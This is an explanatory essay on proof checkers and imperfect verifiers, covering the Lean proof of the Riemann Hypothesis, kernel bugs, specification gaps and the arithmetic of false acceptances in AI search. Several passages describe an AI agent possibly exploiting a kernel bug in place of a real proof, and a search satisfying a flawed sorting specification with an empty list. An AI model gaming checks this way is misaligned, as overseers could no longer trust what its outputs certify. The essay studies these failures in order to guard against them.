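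Andrew Sutherland of MIT published a log of his own checks of the proof (Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*). All 175,187 files compiled. The exported proof takes up about 62 gigabytes. The checker nanoda, written in Rust, accepted it in 28 minutes on 80 processor threads, and another checker, con-leche, took just over three minutes on 64. Finding the proof had taken about six weeks. Sutherland ran the checks with Claude Code, which is made by the company that produced the proof. But he posted the files and commands, so anyone with roughly 100 gigabytes of memory can repeat the main checks.

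His log also records some failures, none of them a rejection. Five files ran past the default step limit of a third checker, lean4lean, and passed once he raised it. The kernel can accept a step by running a computation, and a short proof can require a long one. Lean therefore doesn't quite fit the definition of an NP verifier, which has to be fast relative to the length of the witness. Older copies of con-leche and a related checker, con-ron, couldn't check the proof because they didn't support one type of definition in it. These were failures of completeness, and their only effect was delay.

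The generalised version that Sutherland checked covers Dirichlet L-functions, which are relatives of the zeta function, but not the wider families to which people have extended the hypothesis. Some of his slower checks were still running on 22 November, according to menow.fr's *Claude face à Riemann*, but Xataka reports that he put the chance that something was amiss at "approximately zero".

Mathematicians still have to understand the proof. International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Oxford mathematician James Maynard called it "slightly unsatisfying" that the proof came from AI and noted that no human yet fully understands it. Slashdot's *The New 'Riemann Hypothesis' Proof Has Been Confirmed in Mathlib/Lean Communities* (2026) quotes Sutherland as saying that there is "much work to be done to understand the mathematical details".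 Michael Rubinstein of the University of Waterloo has posted a draft explanation, and Alpöge wants to simplify the argument and write it up.

The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers a million dollars for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November. Its rules require publication in a qualifying outlet, a wait of at least two years and general acceptance by mathematicians, as unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026) explains. Its president, Martin Bridson, said the rules date from "a pre-AI era" and that the institute hasn't decided whether to award the prize.

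The *Leiden Declaration on Artificial Intelligence and Mathematics* values proofs both for their certainty and for the understanding they give. Lean supplies only the certainty. Checking a proof without fully understanding it isn't entirely new. In 2020 the Fields medallist Peter Scholze challenged Lean users to check one of his theorems, which he had some doubts about. Johan Commelin's team verified and simplified the proof "without fully understanding" it, according to a presentation by Lean (2026), though Scholze had at least written that proof himself.

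### Bugs, axioms and definitions

A kernel can have bugs, like any other software. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (September 2026) presented a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean marked as checked. The bug affected every stable version up to 4.33.1. Sutherland compiled the Riemann library with 4.33.1, so a clean compilation alone should not have convinced anyone. The other checkers add assurance because different people wrote them, some in different languages, so they are unlikely all to contain the same mistake.

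In *Riemann con leche* (2026), Joachim Breitner, who wrote con-leche, reports that for years people found very few bugs that could let a false proof through. Then AI models became very good at finding bugs, and in 2026 there was a short spike of them in Lean's kernel, the other Lean checkers and rival proof assistants. Some people began to worry that an AI agent, told to prove a hard theorem, might look for a kernel bug instead. Breitner hasn't seen an agent do this without being asked. The worry is still reasonable, because a proof checker has to be sound even against a deliberate search for bugs.

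Lean's developers and users responded by encouraging people to write more checkers, of which there are now 36, and by starting to verify the checkers themselves. The checkers con-leche and con-ron come with a formal proof that they never accept a false theorem. The proof assumes that set theory is sound. Some such assumption is unavoidable, because Gödel also showed that a consistent system this strong can't prove its own consistency.

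Lean proofs also start from axioms, and an author can add new ones. Someone who adds the Riemann hypothesis as an axiom can prove it in one line, and the kernel will accept the proof. Lean therefore has a command that lists every axiom a theorem depends on. For Alpöge's theorems it listed only the three standard ones.

Definitions are harder to audit, because no command can tell whether a definition means what its name suggests. Every function in Lean needs a value for every input, so Mathlib sets 1/0 equal to 0, and for whole numbers 3 − 5 is also 0. These conventions do no harm to someone who knows them, but they can change what a carelessly written statement means. The same issue shows up in Mathlib's version of the Riemann hypothesis:

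> For every complex number s, if ζ(s) = 0, s is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, and s ≠ 1, then the real part of s is 1/2.

Textbooks usually leave out the condition "s ≠ 1" because the zeta function has no value at that point. Lean requires the function to have a value there, so the definition excludes the point explicitly.

There are good reasons to trust this definition. Loeffler and Stoll described it in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025), a year before the proof, so nobody could have tailored it to the proof. The same project also proved Dirichlet's theorem on primes in arithmetic progressions, which would have been difficult with a faulty definition of the functions involved. Most new theorems don't have this kind of evidence for their definitions.

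### Erdős problem 124

The *specification gap* is the difference between the statement a checker tests and what its user meant. A flawless kernel does not narrow it, as an episode from November 2025 shows.

Paul Erdős left behind hundreds of open problems. Number 124 starts with a list of different whole numbers, each at least 3, such as 3, 4 and 7. Write down the powers of each:

> 1, 3, 9, 27, … and 1, 4, 16, 64, … and 1, 7, 49, 343, …

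The problem is whether every sufficiently large whole number can be made by adding some of these powers, using each entry at most once. One condition is that the fractions 1/(d − 1), one for each number d on the list, add to at least 1. Here they are 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, which add to exactly 1.

Aristotle, an AI system from the company Harmonic, took about six hours to find a proof that Lean accepted, but it had proved an easier version of the problem, in which the sums may use the 1s. For a short while the proof was mistaken for the solution to a problem that had been open for nearly thirty years. Erdős had stated the problem in several papers, and some of them left out a condition. In the harder version, which he published with Stefan Burr, Ronald Graham and Wen-Ching Winnie Li in 1996, the sums may not use the 1s, or more generally any powers below a chosen exponent, and the numbers on the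 list must then have no common factor.

That version is much easier. The proof goes through all the powers in order of size. Let x be the next power, and for each d on the list, let dᵐ be the first power of d not yet used, so dᵐ is at least x. The powers of d already used, from 1 up to dᵐ⁻¹, add up to (dᵐ − 1)/(d − 1), which is at least (x − 1)/(d − 1). Adding this up over the whole list gives at least x − 1, because the fractions 1/(d − 1) sum to at least 1. So each new power is at most one more than the sum of all the earlier ones. If the earlier powers make every number up to their sum, then adding x extends the range without leaving a gap. Repeating this step covers every positive whole number.

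Without the 1s, the argument fails at the start because nothing on the list above makes 1 or 2. The harder version was still open when Aristotle's proof appeared.

The proof was correct, and so was the kernel's check. The error was in the statement and came from Erdős's own papers. It went unnoticed for years, until a system solved the problem as written. A mathematician who found such a short solution to an Erdős problem would probably have become suspicious and checked the sources, but a kernel cannot detect that a theorem is too easy.

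### Verified software

The same method works for programs. A programmer writes a *specification*, a formal statement of what the program should do, and then proves that the program meets it. Rice's theorem rules out a checker for arbitrary programs, but it doesn't prevent this, because the programmer supplies a proof for one particular program. Engineers verify chip designs this way, and researchers in France have used formal verification to catch bugs in software that calculates family benefits (Mehta, *Axiom Math wants to keep AI slop out of mathematics*).

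Even simple specifications are easy to get wrong. Someone who wants a program that sorts a list might require only that each item in the output be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this requirement, and an AI system searching for the easiest program to verify could well find it first. The specification must also require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times.

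For larger programs, writing the specification takes substantial work. In 2009 Gerwin Klein and colleagues reported the verification of seL4, the core of an operating system, written in about 8,700 lines of C. The specification was about 4,900 lines long and took around four person-months to write. The C code took around two person-months, although the team had first spent some two person-years on a prototype in another language. The proof took about twenty person-years, including the tools they built for it. AI could greatly reduce the work of the proof, but someone would still have to decide what the system should do and check that the specification matches that decision.

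In 2017, Pedro Fonseca and colleagues looked for bugs in three formally verified distributed systems, which are programs that run across several computers, and found sixteen. The bugs were in the specifications, the verification tools, and the unverified code that connected the systems to the network and the disk. None was in the verified protocols.

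## How wrong acceptances limit a search

Unlike Lean's kernel, unit tests, model judges and human reviewers all accept some wrong answers. When correct answers are rare enough, even a low rate of wrong acceptances can mean that almost all accepted answers are wrong.

Three numbers determine how much wrong acceptances limit a search. The *base rate* p is the share of proposed answers that are correct before any checking. The *true acceptance rate* t is the probability that the checker accepts a correct answer, and the *false acceptance rate* f is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A perfect checker has t = 1 and f = 0.

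### What an acceptance is worth

Suppose a model generates 10,000 answers and a tenth of them are correct, so p = 0.1. The checker accepts correct answers at a rate of t = 0.95 and wrong ones at a rate of f = 0.05. It therefore accepts 950 of the 1,000 correct answers and 450 of the 9,000 wrong ones, so about 68% of the 1,400 accepted answers are correct.

The general formula is a case of Bayes' rule:

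> share of accepted answers that are correct = pt / (pt + (1 − p)f)

On a harder problem, where p = 0.001, only 10 of the 10,000 answers are correct, and the same checker accepts nine or ten of them. It also accepts about 500 of the 9,990 wrong ones, so only about 2% of the accepted answers are correct. The checker errs at the same rate as before, but far more of the answers it checks are wrong.

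The formula is easier to use in terms of odds. An acceptance multiplies the odds that an answer is correct by t/f, which is 19 for this checker. Odds of 1 to 9 become 19 to 9, and odds of 1 to 999 become 19 to 999. Raising t from 0.95 to 1 would only increase the factor from 19 to 20, so any large improvement has to come from lowering f. For at least half of the accepted answers to be correct, f can be at most pt/(1 − p), which is close to p when p is small and t is near 1. If correct answers become ten times rarer, f therefore has to become about ten times smaller to keep half of the accepted answers correct.

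Searching through every possible answer is an extreme case. A 3-SAT formula with 30 variables has 2³⁰ assignments, a little over a billion. Suppose exactly one satisfies the formula, and the checker always accepts that one but also accepts each wrong assignment with probability 0.001. Across all of them, it will accept about a million wrong assignments. Trying assignments in random order with a perfect checker takes about 540 million tries on average to find the right one. The flawed checker will accept an assignment after about a thousand tries, and that assignment is almost certainly wrong.

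A checker that skips clauses could easily end up accepting one wrong assignment in a thousand. A random assignment satisfies any given clause with probability 7/8. If the clauses are random too, a checker that tests only 52 of them accepts roughly that share of wrong assignments, because (7/8)⁵² is about 0.001. Each further clause it tests removes about an eighth of the wrong assignments that remain, and it must test more than 150 clauses in total before only about one is left. Every extra variable doubles the number of wrong assignments, but testing about five more clauses offsets that. Formulas are a favorable case because each test is quick and the list of things to test is complete, whereas a reviewer of a legal brief has no such list.

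The same arithmetic appears in recent work on AI systems. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives the t = 1 case of the formula for a model that learns mathematical reasoning from its own accepted answers. It shows that the share of wrong answers among those accepted rises as the model's ability falls. *NOVA* (2026) studies AI systems that keep whatever passes the check and build on it. It concludes that limiting wrong acceptances takes more and more checking effort near the frontier of discovery, where new correct results are rare.

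### Drawing more candidates

People often deal with a low base rate by drawing more candidates. Suppose they draw k independent candidates for one problem and submit a random one of those the checker accepts, or nothing if it accepts none. Let s = pt + (1 − p)f be the chance that the checker accepts any single candidate. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, proves that

> P(the submitted answer is correct) = (pt / s) × (1 − (1 − s)ᵏ).

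The first factor is the share from Bayes' rule, which doesn't depend on k. The second is the chance that the checker accepts at least one candidate. More candidates therefore raise only the chance of having something to submit.

Researchers often report a different number, *pass@k*, also called coverage. This is the chance that at least one of k candidates is correct, or 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With a perfect checker, pass@k is also the accuracy of the submitted answer. Here is how far the two diverge for the harder problem above, with p = 0.001, t = 0.95 and f = 0.05:

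| Candidates drawn (k) | At least one is correct (pass@k) | Checker accepts at least one | Submitted answer is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 5.1% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1.0% | 40.7% | 0.8% |
| 100 | 9.5% | 99.5% | 1.9% |
| 1,000 | 63.2% | nearly 100% | 1.9% |
| 10,000 | nearly 100% | nearly 100% | 1.9% |

Ten thousand candidates almost certainly include a correct one, but the checker also accepts about 500 wrong ones, and its output doesn't show which is which. The chance of submitting a wrong answer rises from 5% with one candidate to 98% with ten thousand. With one candidate, the checker usually accepts nothing, so the user at least knows that they have no answer.

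Real systems show a similar gap. Iyengar looked at 128 problems from MATH, a set of competition problems, with 10,000 answers to each from the model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. At least one answer was correct for 98% of the problems. Submitting the most common answer, a crude kind of checker, was right only about 43% of the time.

The harm from wrong acceptances is easy to miss in small experiments. Iyengar also shows that they lower the success rate by at most k × f, compared with a checker that has the same t and never accepts a wrong answer. If f is 0.0001, a trial with 100 candidates loses at most one percentage point, and the checker looks perfect. Such a trial can't show whether the checker is reliable enough for a search that draws a million candidates for a much harder problem.

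Wrong rejections matter most when there are few candidates, because a user with many can wait for another correct one. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software issues, an AI agent resolved 32.5% of issues with one attempt at each. When a model judge filtered those attempts, the figure fell to 25.1%, because the judge rejected correct fixes and there was no second attempt to replace them.

Wrong acceptances also shorten the search. The average number of draws until the first acceptance is 1/s, which is about 20 for the checker in the table and 1,000 for a perfect checker. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) tested ways of spreading a fixed budget over many problems, including a method that keeps working on each problem until the checker accepts an answer. At intermediate budgets, wrong acceptances raised the number of problems this method solved correctly, because it stopped sooner on hard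 problems and had more attempts left for easier ones. The hard problems still ended up with wrong answers.

### Weak models and unit tests

*The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan, 2024) gave the first clear account of this ceiling for language models. At the time, many researchers hoped that a weak, cheap model could match a strong one by retrying until an answer passed a test.

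The study used HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short programming tasks, with the few unit tests supplied for each task as the checker. To find out which accepted programs were correct, it ran them on HumanEval+ and MBPP+, which add many more tests for the same tasks. The models came from several families, including Llama, Cohere's Command and GPT-4o. Each model generated at least 200 programs per task on HumanEval+ and 50 on MBPP+.

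The weaker a model was, the larger the share of its accepted programs that failed the extended tests. Some models were so weak that even their accepted programs were correct less often than GPT-4o's first attempt. Such a model could not match GPT-4o however many more programs it sampled, because sampling doesn't change the share of accepted programs that are wrong. Tasks with poor tests accounted for most of the effect.

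Most of the wrong programs that passed the basic tests had ordinary bugs. One task was to return only the positive numbers in a list. A program that converted every number to a whole number passed because the basic tests contained only whole numbers. Other programs failed on an empty list or were too slow for large inputs. The wrong programs also tended to be worse in ways the tests didn't cover, such as naming and comments.

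The setting was favourable in some ways, since people had written the tests and Stroebl and colleagues treat them as never rejecting a correct program. In everyday use, a model would often write the tests too, which could add wrong rejections and new gaps. But the study covered only short coding tasks and didn't include attempts to repair programs that had passed the tests. The models are also more than two years old. Newer ones have higher base rates on tasks like these, but people give them much harder tasks.

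### Why a few attempts can be best

So far a wrong answer has counted as no worse than no answer. In practice, a bug that gets through the tests may do more harm than a correct program does good. Stroebl and colleagues gave a correct submission a reward of 1, a wrong one a penalty of 0, 1, 2, 4 or 8, and no submission a score of 0. They then measured the average score for every limit on the number of attempts up to 200. The best limit was often below 10, even though the score subtracted nothing for the computation each attempt used. With a penalty of 4, the best limit was at most five for all four of the Llama and Code Llama models they plotted. For some combinations of model and penalty it was zero, meaning that the user would do better not to ask the model.

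This is consistent with the formula, which applies to one problem at a time. For a single problem, the share of correct answers among those accepted doesn't depend on the number of attempts. In a set of problems, the easy ones drop out after a few attempts, and later acceptances come mostly from the hard ones.

For example, suppose half the tasks are easy, with p = 0.5, and half are hard, with p = 0.01, and the checker has t = 1 and f = 0.05. If a correct answer earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4 points, an accepted answer is worth submitting only when its chance of being correct is above 80%, since 0.8 × 1 = 0.2 × 4. On the first attempt, 87% of accepted answers are correct. Only tasks with no accepted answer yet get another attempt, and the share falls to 81% on the second attempt and 71% on the third. The user should therefore stop after two attempts.

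For Llama-3.1-70B the share of wrong answers rose steeply with the number of attempts, but for Code Llama and the Command models it rose slowly, so the best limit on attempts was much higher. Stroebl and colleagues could not explain the difference. *Mining or Synthesis?* describes a similar effect in training data. Heavy sampling lets in accepted solutions to problems that the model almost never gets right, and a smaller sample would have filtered those problems out.

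### Better models and subtler mistakes

The false acceptance rate depends on both the checker and the source of the wrong answers, since some wrong answers are more convincing than others.

Iyengar measured f on HumanEval for 17 models and found that it rose almost in step with ability. The basic tests accepted 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Iyengar and Stroebl and colleagues use the term "false positive rate" differently, so their findings sound like opposites. Iyengar uses it for the share of *wrong* programs that the tests accept, while Stroebl and colleagues mostly use it for the share of *accepted* programs that are wrong.

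A strong model's wrong programs can pass the tests more often than a weak model's, even when a larger share of its accepted programs are correct. Suppose, for illustration, that the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, that the tests accept every correct program, and that f, the share of wrong programs the tests accept, has the values Iyengar measured. Then 88% of the weak model's accepted programs are correct, and 97% of the strong model's. Each of the strong model's wrong programs is about twenty times as likely to pass, but it writes far fewer of them.

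This is worrying for oversight because people who measure a checker's error rate on a weak model's answers and then use the checker on a strong model will probably underestimate f. On easy tasks, the strong model's higher p makes up for the higher f, but on tasks that are hard even for the strong model, p is low and f is high. If a checker gives a score, people can adjust the threshold for accepting an answer, which they can't do with a pass/fail test. With a fixed threshold, 16 of 19 scoring models accepted wrong answers more often from the stronger of two Llama models, but the difference vanished once Iyengar set a separate threshold for each Llama model.

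### Raising the threshold

A checker that gives scores has a separate pair of rates, t and f, for each threshold, and a stricter threshold usually lowers both. Plotting t against f for all thresholds gives the *ROC curve* (for "receiver operating characteristic", a term from early signal detection theory). The curve runs from the origin, where the checker accepts nothing, to the top right corner, where it accepts everything.

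Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *ROC-n-reroll*, used this curve to find out how much a user can gain by being stricter and drawing more candidates until one passes. For a given question, they prove, the accuracy of this method depends only on the base rate and the ROC curve. As the user tightens the threshold, f goes to zero, and what matters is how quickly t goes to zero with it. If r is the slope of the curve at the origin, the accuracy approaches

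> rp / (rp + 1 − p).

This is Bayes' rule again, with r in place of t/f. If p = 0.1, the limit is 68% for r = 19 and 92% for r = 100. Tightening the threshold from t = 0.95 and f = 0.05 to t = 0.095 and f = 0.005 would raise the average number of draws from 7 to 71 without improving accuracy, because t/f would still be 19. Accuracy reaches 100% if some correct answers score higher than every wrong one, or if the curve rises vertically from the origin, since t/f then grows without bound.

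Early results don't show the slope at the origin. The gain from the first few extra draws depends on the other end of the curve, where the checker rejects only the worst answers, and two checkers' curves can match there but differ completely near the origin. Dorner and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any early trend is compatible with an eventual accuracy of 0% or 100%. In their experiment on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, a small Qwen model was the solver and two larger ones were the checkers. The two checkers did equally well at low budgets, but a clear gap opened as the budget grew.

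Picking the highest-scoring of a fixed number of candidates has the same limit, but usually needs more draws to get equally close. *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport* (2025) extends this kind of analysis by combining the ROC curve with how well the solver's candidates cover the good answers. It also notes that earlier theory rarely allowed for checker errors.

### Levin's universal search

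All these limits come from the checker, so a cleverer search doesn't remove them. They apply even to an algorithm that is, in one sense, already as fast as any search can be.

Leonid Levin's *Universal Sequential Search Problems*, the paper that contained his version of Cook's theorem, also states that every search problem has an algorithm whose running time is optimal up to a constant factor and a small added term. Levin gave no proof, and *Levin's Great Discoveries* (2011) describes the result as a gem that readers missed in their excitement over the rest of the paper. It was the result Levin had cared about most. He recalls in *Hardness of Search Problems* that his teacher Andrei Kolmogorov found the optimal algorithm too abstract and straightforward to publish, and agreed to support publication only if Levin included his results on universal problems, now called NP-complete.

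Universal search runs every possible program at once. A program l bits long gets a 2⁻ˡ share of the computing time, so shorter programs run faster. The verifier checks each output, and the search stops at the first one that passes. If some program of l bits solves the problem in T steps, including the check, then the search needs 2ˡ × T steps, up to a small factor. Since l doesn't depend on the size of the problem, 2ˡ counts as a constant.

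Even for a short program of 1,000 bits, the constant is about 10³⁰¹. Schaul and Schmidhuber, in *Towards Practical Universal Search*, say this is why the method is rarely used, and reduce the constant by giving short codes to instructions that suit the problem. Hutter, in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm*, describes a method that runs within a factor of five of the fastest algorithm that provably solves a problem, but adds a very large fixed amount of time.

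Still, if P = NP, some program finds satisfying assignments in polynomial time, and by the theorem the universal search is slower only by a constant factor. So we already have an algorithm that solves every satisfiable formula in polynomial time if any algorithm does. *On Optimal Inverters* states the contrapositive, that P ≠ NP if Levin's algorithm is not polynomial on satisfiable formulas, and credits the result to Yuri Gurevich.

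The only information the universal search uses about the problem is whether the verifier accepts an output. That is enough with a perfect verifier, which stops the search only at a correct answer. With a flawed verifier, the search returns whatever passes soonest, and it gives the most time to short programs with simple outputs. For example, an empty list satisfies the faulty specification for sorting. A program that returns an empty list is very short, so the search would probably find it long before it found a real sorting method.

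A low f on programs that people wrote in good faith does not protect against this kind of search, because a single wrongly accepted answer can end the search if it is easy to reach.

### What P = NP would change

Suppose that P = NP and that someone has a practical algorithm for solving NP problems. Given any fast checker, they could quickly find an answer that it accepts, if one exists. If the checker is sound, the answer is correct.

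Most checkers for real tasks are *proxy checkers*, which test something correlated with what the user wants. A test suite is a proxy for a working program, and a reader's approval is a proxy for an accurate report. With a proxy, the algorithm would find an answer that passes the tests or gets approval, but nothing would make it more likely to choose the passing answers that the user wanted. The user could add requirements, but only ones they can write as fast checks, and a complete set of those would already be a sound checker.

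If P = NP, however, people could replace some proxies with exact checks. People often test a program on a few inputs because testing all of them would take too long. Suppose they have an exact specification that is quick to check on any one input, and the program has a reasonable time limit. Then "this program breaks the specification on some input of up to 1,000 bits" is an NP claim. A fast algorithm for NP would determine whether the claim is true, so they could replace the tests with a complete check. They could also use it to check whether a delivery route is the shortest possible.

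P = NP would help where users can state exactly what they want but checking it takes too much computation. It would not close the specification gap, because the algorithm would satisfy a sorting specification that wrongly allows an empty list as readily as the correct one. A legal brief or a research plan has no exact specification, so for those tasks a faster search would mainly be quicker to find bad answers that the checker accepts.

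## When repeated or step-by-step checking repairs the errors

So far, the checker has run once on each finished answer. An unreliable checker can also run several times, or run on partial answers before a mistake has spread. How much this helps depends mainly on whether the checker repeats its errors when it runs again on the same answer.

An *independent error* is one whose chance of occurring doesn't depend on earlier checks, so a second check may well be right. A *persistent error* recurs every time the checker evaluates the same answer. For example, a test suite with no empty lists will pass a program that fails only on empty lists, however many times the suite runs.

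### Taking a majority vote

Suppose a checker gives the wrong verdict with probability e, where e is below 1/2, and all its errors are independent. Run it k times on the same answer and go with the majority. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent random quantities, gives

> P(the majority is wrong) ≤ exp(−2k(1/2 − e)²).

On average, a fraction e of the verdicts is wrong, and the majority is wrong only if at least half of the verdicts are. With e = 0.1, each extra check reduces the bound on the probability of a wrong majority by about 27%.

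A 3-SAT formula with 30 variables has 2³⁰ possible assignments. If a checker errs 10% of the time in both directions, checking every assignment once would let through about 107 million wrong ones. To keep the chance of even one wrong majority below 1%, we can let each majority fail with probability at most 0.01/2³⁰, or about nine in a trillion. The majority-vote formula then gives k = 80 checks per assignment, and a sharper bound gives 50. With a million times as many candidates, about 43 more checks for each would be enough.

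Most of those 80 checks are unnecessary when a candidate is obviously bad after three or four. A method that needs fewer checks keeps a running score for each candidate, adding 1 for an acceptance and subtracting 1 for a rejection. It discards the candidate at −3 and accepts it at +12. This method discards a correct candidate about once in 730 times, and the chance that any of the billion wrong ones reaches +12 is about 0.4%. The total risk is still below 1%, but a wrong candidate now takes fewer than four checks on average.

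Repetition can work even if the checker is wrong more than half the time on one kind of answer, as long as it accepts correct answers at a higher rate, t, than wrong ones, f. If the checker runs k times independently and an answer passes when the fraction of acceptances is above the midpoint of t and f, the probability of error is at most exp(−k(t − f)²/2). A checker that accepts a correct answer 40% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time is nearly useless on a single run, but after a thousand independent runs the bound is about two in a billion.

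### Freivalds' test

Some checkers make independent errors by design. In 1977 Rūsiņš Freivalds described one for matrix multiplication. To check a claim that the product of two n × n matrices A and B is C, the checker picks a list r of n random zeros and ones, computes B·r, then A·(B·r), and compares the result with C·r. This takes about 3n² multiplications, while computing the product by the school method takes n³. When n = 1,000, that is about three million multiplications instead of a billion.

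Here is a small case, in which the claimed product has one wrong entry:

> For A = (1 2 / 3 4) and B = (5 6 / 7 8), the claimed product is C = (19 22 / 43 51), but the last entry should be 50.

With r = (1, 1), A·(B·r) is (41, 93) and C·r is (41, 94), so the checker rejects the claim. With r = (1, 0), both sides are (19, 43), and it accepts. The mistake is in the second column of C, so the checker catches it exactly when the second entry of r is 1, which happens half the time.

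Freivalds' test never rejects a correct product, and it accepts a wrong one with probability at most 1/2. If C is wrong, the difference AB − C has a nonzero entry in some row i and column j. Whatever the other entries of the random list r are, at most one of the two possible values for its j-th entry makes row i of the difference times r equal zero. The probability that twenty runs with fresh random lists all accept a wrong product is therefore less than one in a million.

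The checker has to choose r after it receives C. If it used r = (1, 0) every time, it would miss every mistake in the second column. Running the test again would not catch them, because runs that reuse the same random numbers do not make independent errors.

### BPP and MA

Complexity theory has classes for checkers like this. *BPP* (bounded-error probabilistic polynomial time) is the class of decision problems that some polynomial-time algorithm, using coin tosses, answers correctly with probability at least 2/3 on every input. *MA* (named for Merlin, the prover, and Arthur, the verifier) is the version of NP in which the verifier may toss coins after it receives the witness. If the true answer is yes, some witness makes the verifier accept with probability at least 2/3, and if it is no, the verifier rejects any given witness with probability at least 2/3.

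The success probability of 2/3 is arbitrary, because repeating the check with fresh random bits and taking the majority answer can bring it as close to 1 as desired. By Hoeffding's bound, about 1,250 runs reduce the error probability from 1/3 to below 2⁻¹⁰⁰, which makes an error far less likely than a hardware fault during the computation.

Enough repetition even protects against someone who sees the coin tosses in advance. If a witness has m bits, there are 2ᵐ possible witnesses. Suppose the verifier repeats its check until the error for each witness is below 2⁻⁽ᵐ⁺⁷⁾. Then for a false claim, the chance that the coin tosses let even one witness pass is below 1%. Checkers that err at random are therefore almost as good as perfect ones, and most theorists expect BPP = P and MA = NP.

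Both definitions limit the error on *every* input, though. A real checker's measured error rate is usually an average over many answers, so a checker that is right 90% of the time on average may be wrong about some answers every time it checks them.

### Errors that come back

The average alone doesn't show what repetition will do. Here are three checkers that all have an average error of 10%:

| How the checker errs | Error with one check | Error with a majority of very many checks |
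|---|---|---|
| It errs 10% of the time on every answer | 10% | almost 0% |
| It is always wrong about 10% of answers and always right about the rest | 10% | 10% |
| It errs 60% of the time on 15% of answers and about 1% of the time on the rest | 10% | 15% |

Repeating the third checker and taking a majority vote makes it worse. A majority vote increases the chance of whichever verdict the checker is more likely to give, and on 15% of answers that verdict is wrong.

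Persistent errors limit the accuracy of any search that relies on the checker. In the harder example above, the checker has t = 0.95 and f = 0.05, and one answer in a thousand is correct, so only 2% of the answers it accepts are correct. If one wrong acceptance in five is persistent and all its other errors are independent, unlimited repetition raises t to 1 but lowers f only to 0.01. By the acceptance formula, about 9% of the accepted answers are then correct, and further checks don't raise that share.

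This failure is easy to overlook because a checker whose errors are all persistent gives the same verdict on every run. Rerunning a model judge and getting the same verdict shows that the verdict is stable, but it may still be wrong.

Using several different checkers helps to the extent that they make different mistakes. Suppose many checkers each err on 10% of answers. On a fifth of the answers, something about the answer leads them all to the same verdict, right or wrong, and on the rest they err independently. Their majority is still wrong about 2% of the time, however many checkers vote. To test whether separately written programs fail independently, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 people write the same program from one specification and ran all the versions on a million inputs, in a study published in 1986. The versions were individually reliable, but they failed together far more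 often than independent errors would allow, partly because the same parts of the problem were hard for everyone.

Even the independently written Lean checkers can't outvote a misstated theorem, since all of them test the same statement.

### Searching with noisy answers

If errors are independent, repeating every check about log N times makes a search with N steps reliable. In *Computing with Noisy Information*, Feige, Raghavan and colleagues (1994) asked when the extra log N factor is necessary. In their model, errors are independent, each question gets the right answer with a fixed probability above 1/2, and the whole procedure may fail with probability at most Q.

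The number of extra questions needed to correct for noise depends on the problem. Without noise, it takes N questions to find out whether any of N bits is 1, and the same number to find out whether the number of 1s is even. With noise, the first problem takes on the order of N log(1/Q) questions, so the number of questions per bit doesn't grow with N. The second takes on the order of N log(N/Q), because a single misread bit flips the answer.

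Finding the single best of N items also avoids the extra factor. Feige and colleagues compare one method to a basketball championship. Each pair of teams plays one game in the first round, three in the second, five in the third, and so on, and the winners advance. Each round has half as many pairs as the last, so the total is about 3N games.

Their method for binary search backtracks, an idea that reappears in recent work on language models. Suppose someone is looking for a name's place in a sorted list of a million entries, and each comparison is sometimes wrong. Halving the range 20 times would find the place if every comparison were right, but one wrong comparison leaves a range that doesn't contain it, and further halving can't fix that. So before each halving, the method compares the name with both ends of the current range. If the name seems to lie outside, the method goes back to the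 previous, larger range.

This test can also be wrong, so the method may back out of a correct range. That does little harm as long as each step is more likely to go the right way than the wrong way. If it goes the right way two times in three, the search makes a net gain of one step for every three it takes, on average, so it reaches the right place after about 60 steps, plus some more for safety. At the end of the search, further steps are used to count how often the location has passed. In total, the method needs on the order of log(N/Q) comparisons, which is the best possible up to a constant factor.

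Backtracking of this kind works only if the errors are independent. If the comparison with one particular entry always came out wrong, going back and repeating it would send the search down the same wrong path.

### Quantum search with a faulty checker

Two results in quantum computing show that more than the error rate matters, even when errors are random. Grover's algorithm finds one marked item among N with about √N queries to a checker, while an ordinary computer needs about N.

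Høyer, Mosca and de Wolf proved in *Quantum Search on Bounded-Error Inputs* (2003) that this advantage survives when the checker is a subroutine that errs with probability up to 1/10. Repeating each check log N times would work, but it would multiply the number of runs by about log N. Their algorithm instead alternates between amplifying every item the checker accepts, including false positives, and taking a majority vote over further runs to reduce the false positives. Only the later votes need to be precise, so the early ones can use few runs, and about √N runs are enough in total.

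Regev and Schiff (2012), in *Impossibility of a Quantum Speed-up with a Faulty Oracle*, a result they first published in 2008, considered a checker that does nothing at all with probability p each time the algorithm calls it. They proved that any quantum algorithm then needs more than

> pN / (10(1 − p))

queries. For 2³⁰ items and p = 0.1 that is about 12 million, against some 33,000 for √N. For a fixed p the bound grows in proportion to N, so the advantage over an ordinary computer disappears.

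Grover's algorithm turns the computer's state towards the answer through many small, equal angles. When a call to the checker fails, the later steps turn the state back the other way until another call fails. The state therefore moves back and forth in a random walk, which takes about N steps to cover a distance of √N.

Høyer and colleagues' checker errs inside a computation that the algorithm can run backwards, so the algorithm can undo the errors. Regev and Schiff's fault leaves no record that would allow this. Their result also assumes that the checker is a black box. Someone who has the checker's circuit can apply standard fault-tolerance methods to it and keep the speed-up. *Quantum Advantage with Faulty Oracle* (2024) later showed that an algorithm that uses q queries to a perfect checker can be made robust by using roughly q³ queries instead. Quantum algorithms with a more than cubic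 advantage therefore keep some of it, but this method does not preserve Grover's advantage, which is only quadratic.

### Checking partial answers

A language model writes its answer one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time. A *process verifier* is a checker that judges partial answers, so the model can drop a bad start before finishing the answer.

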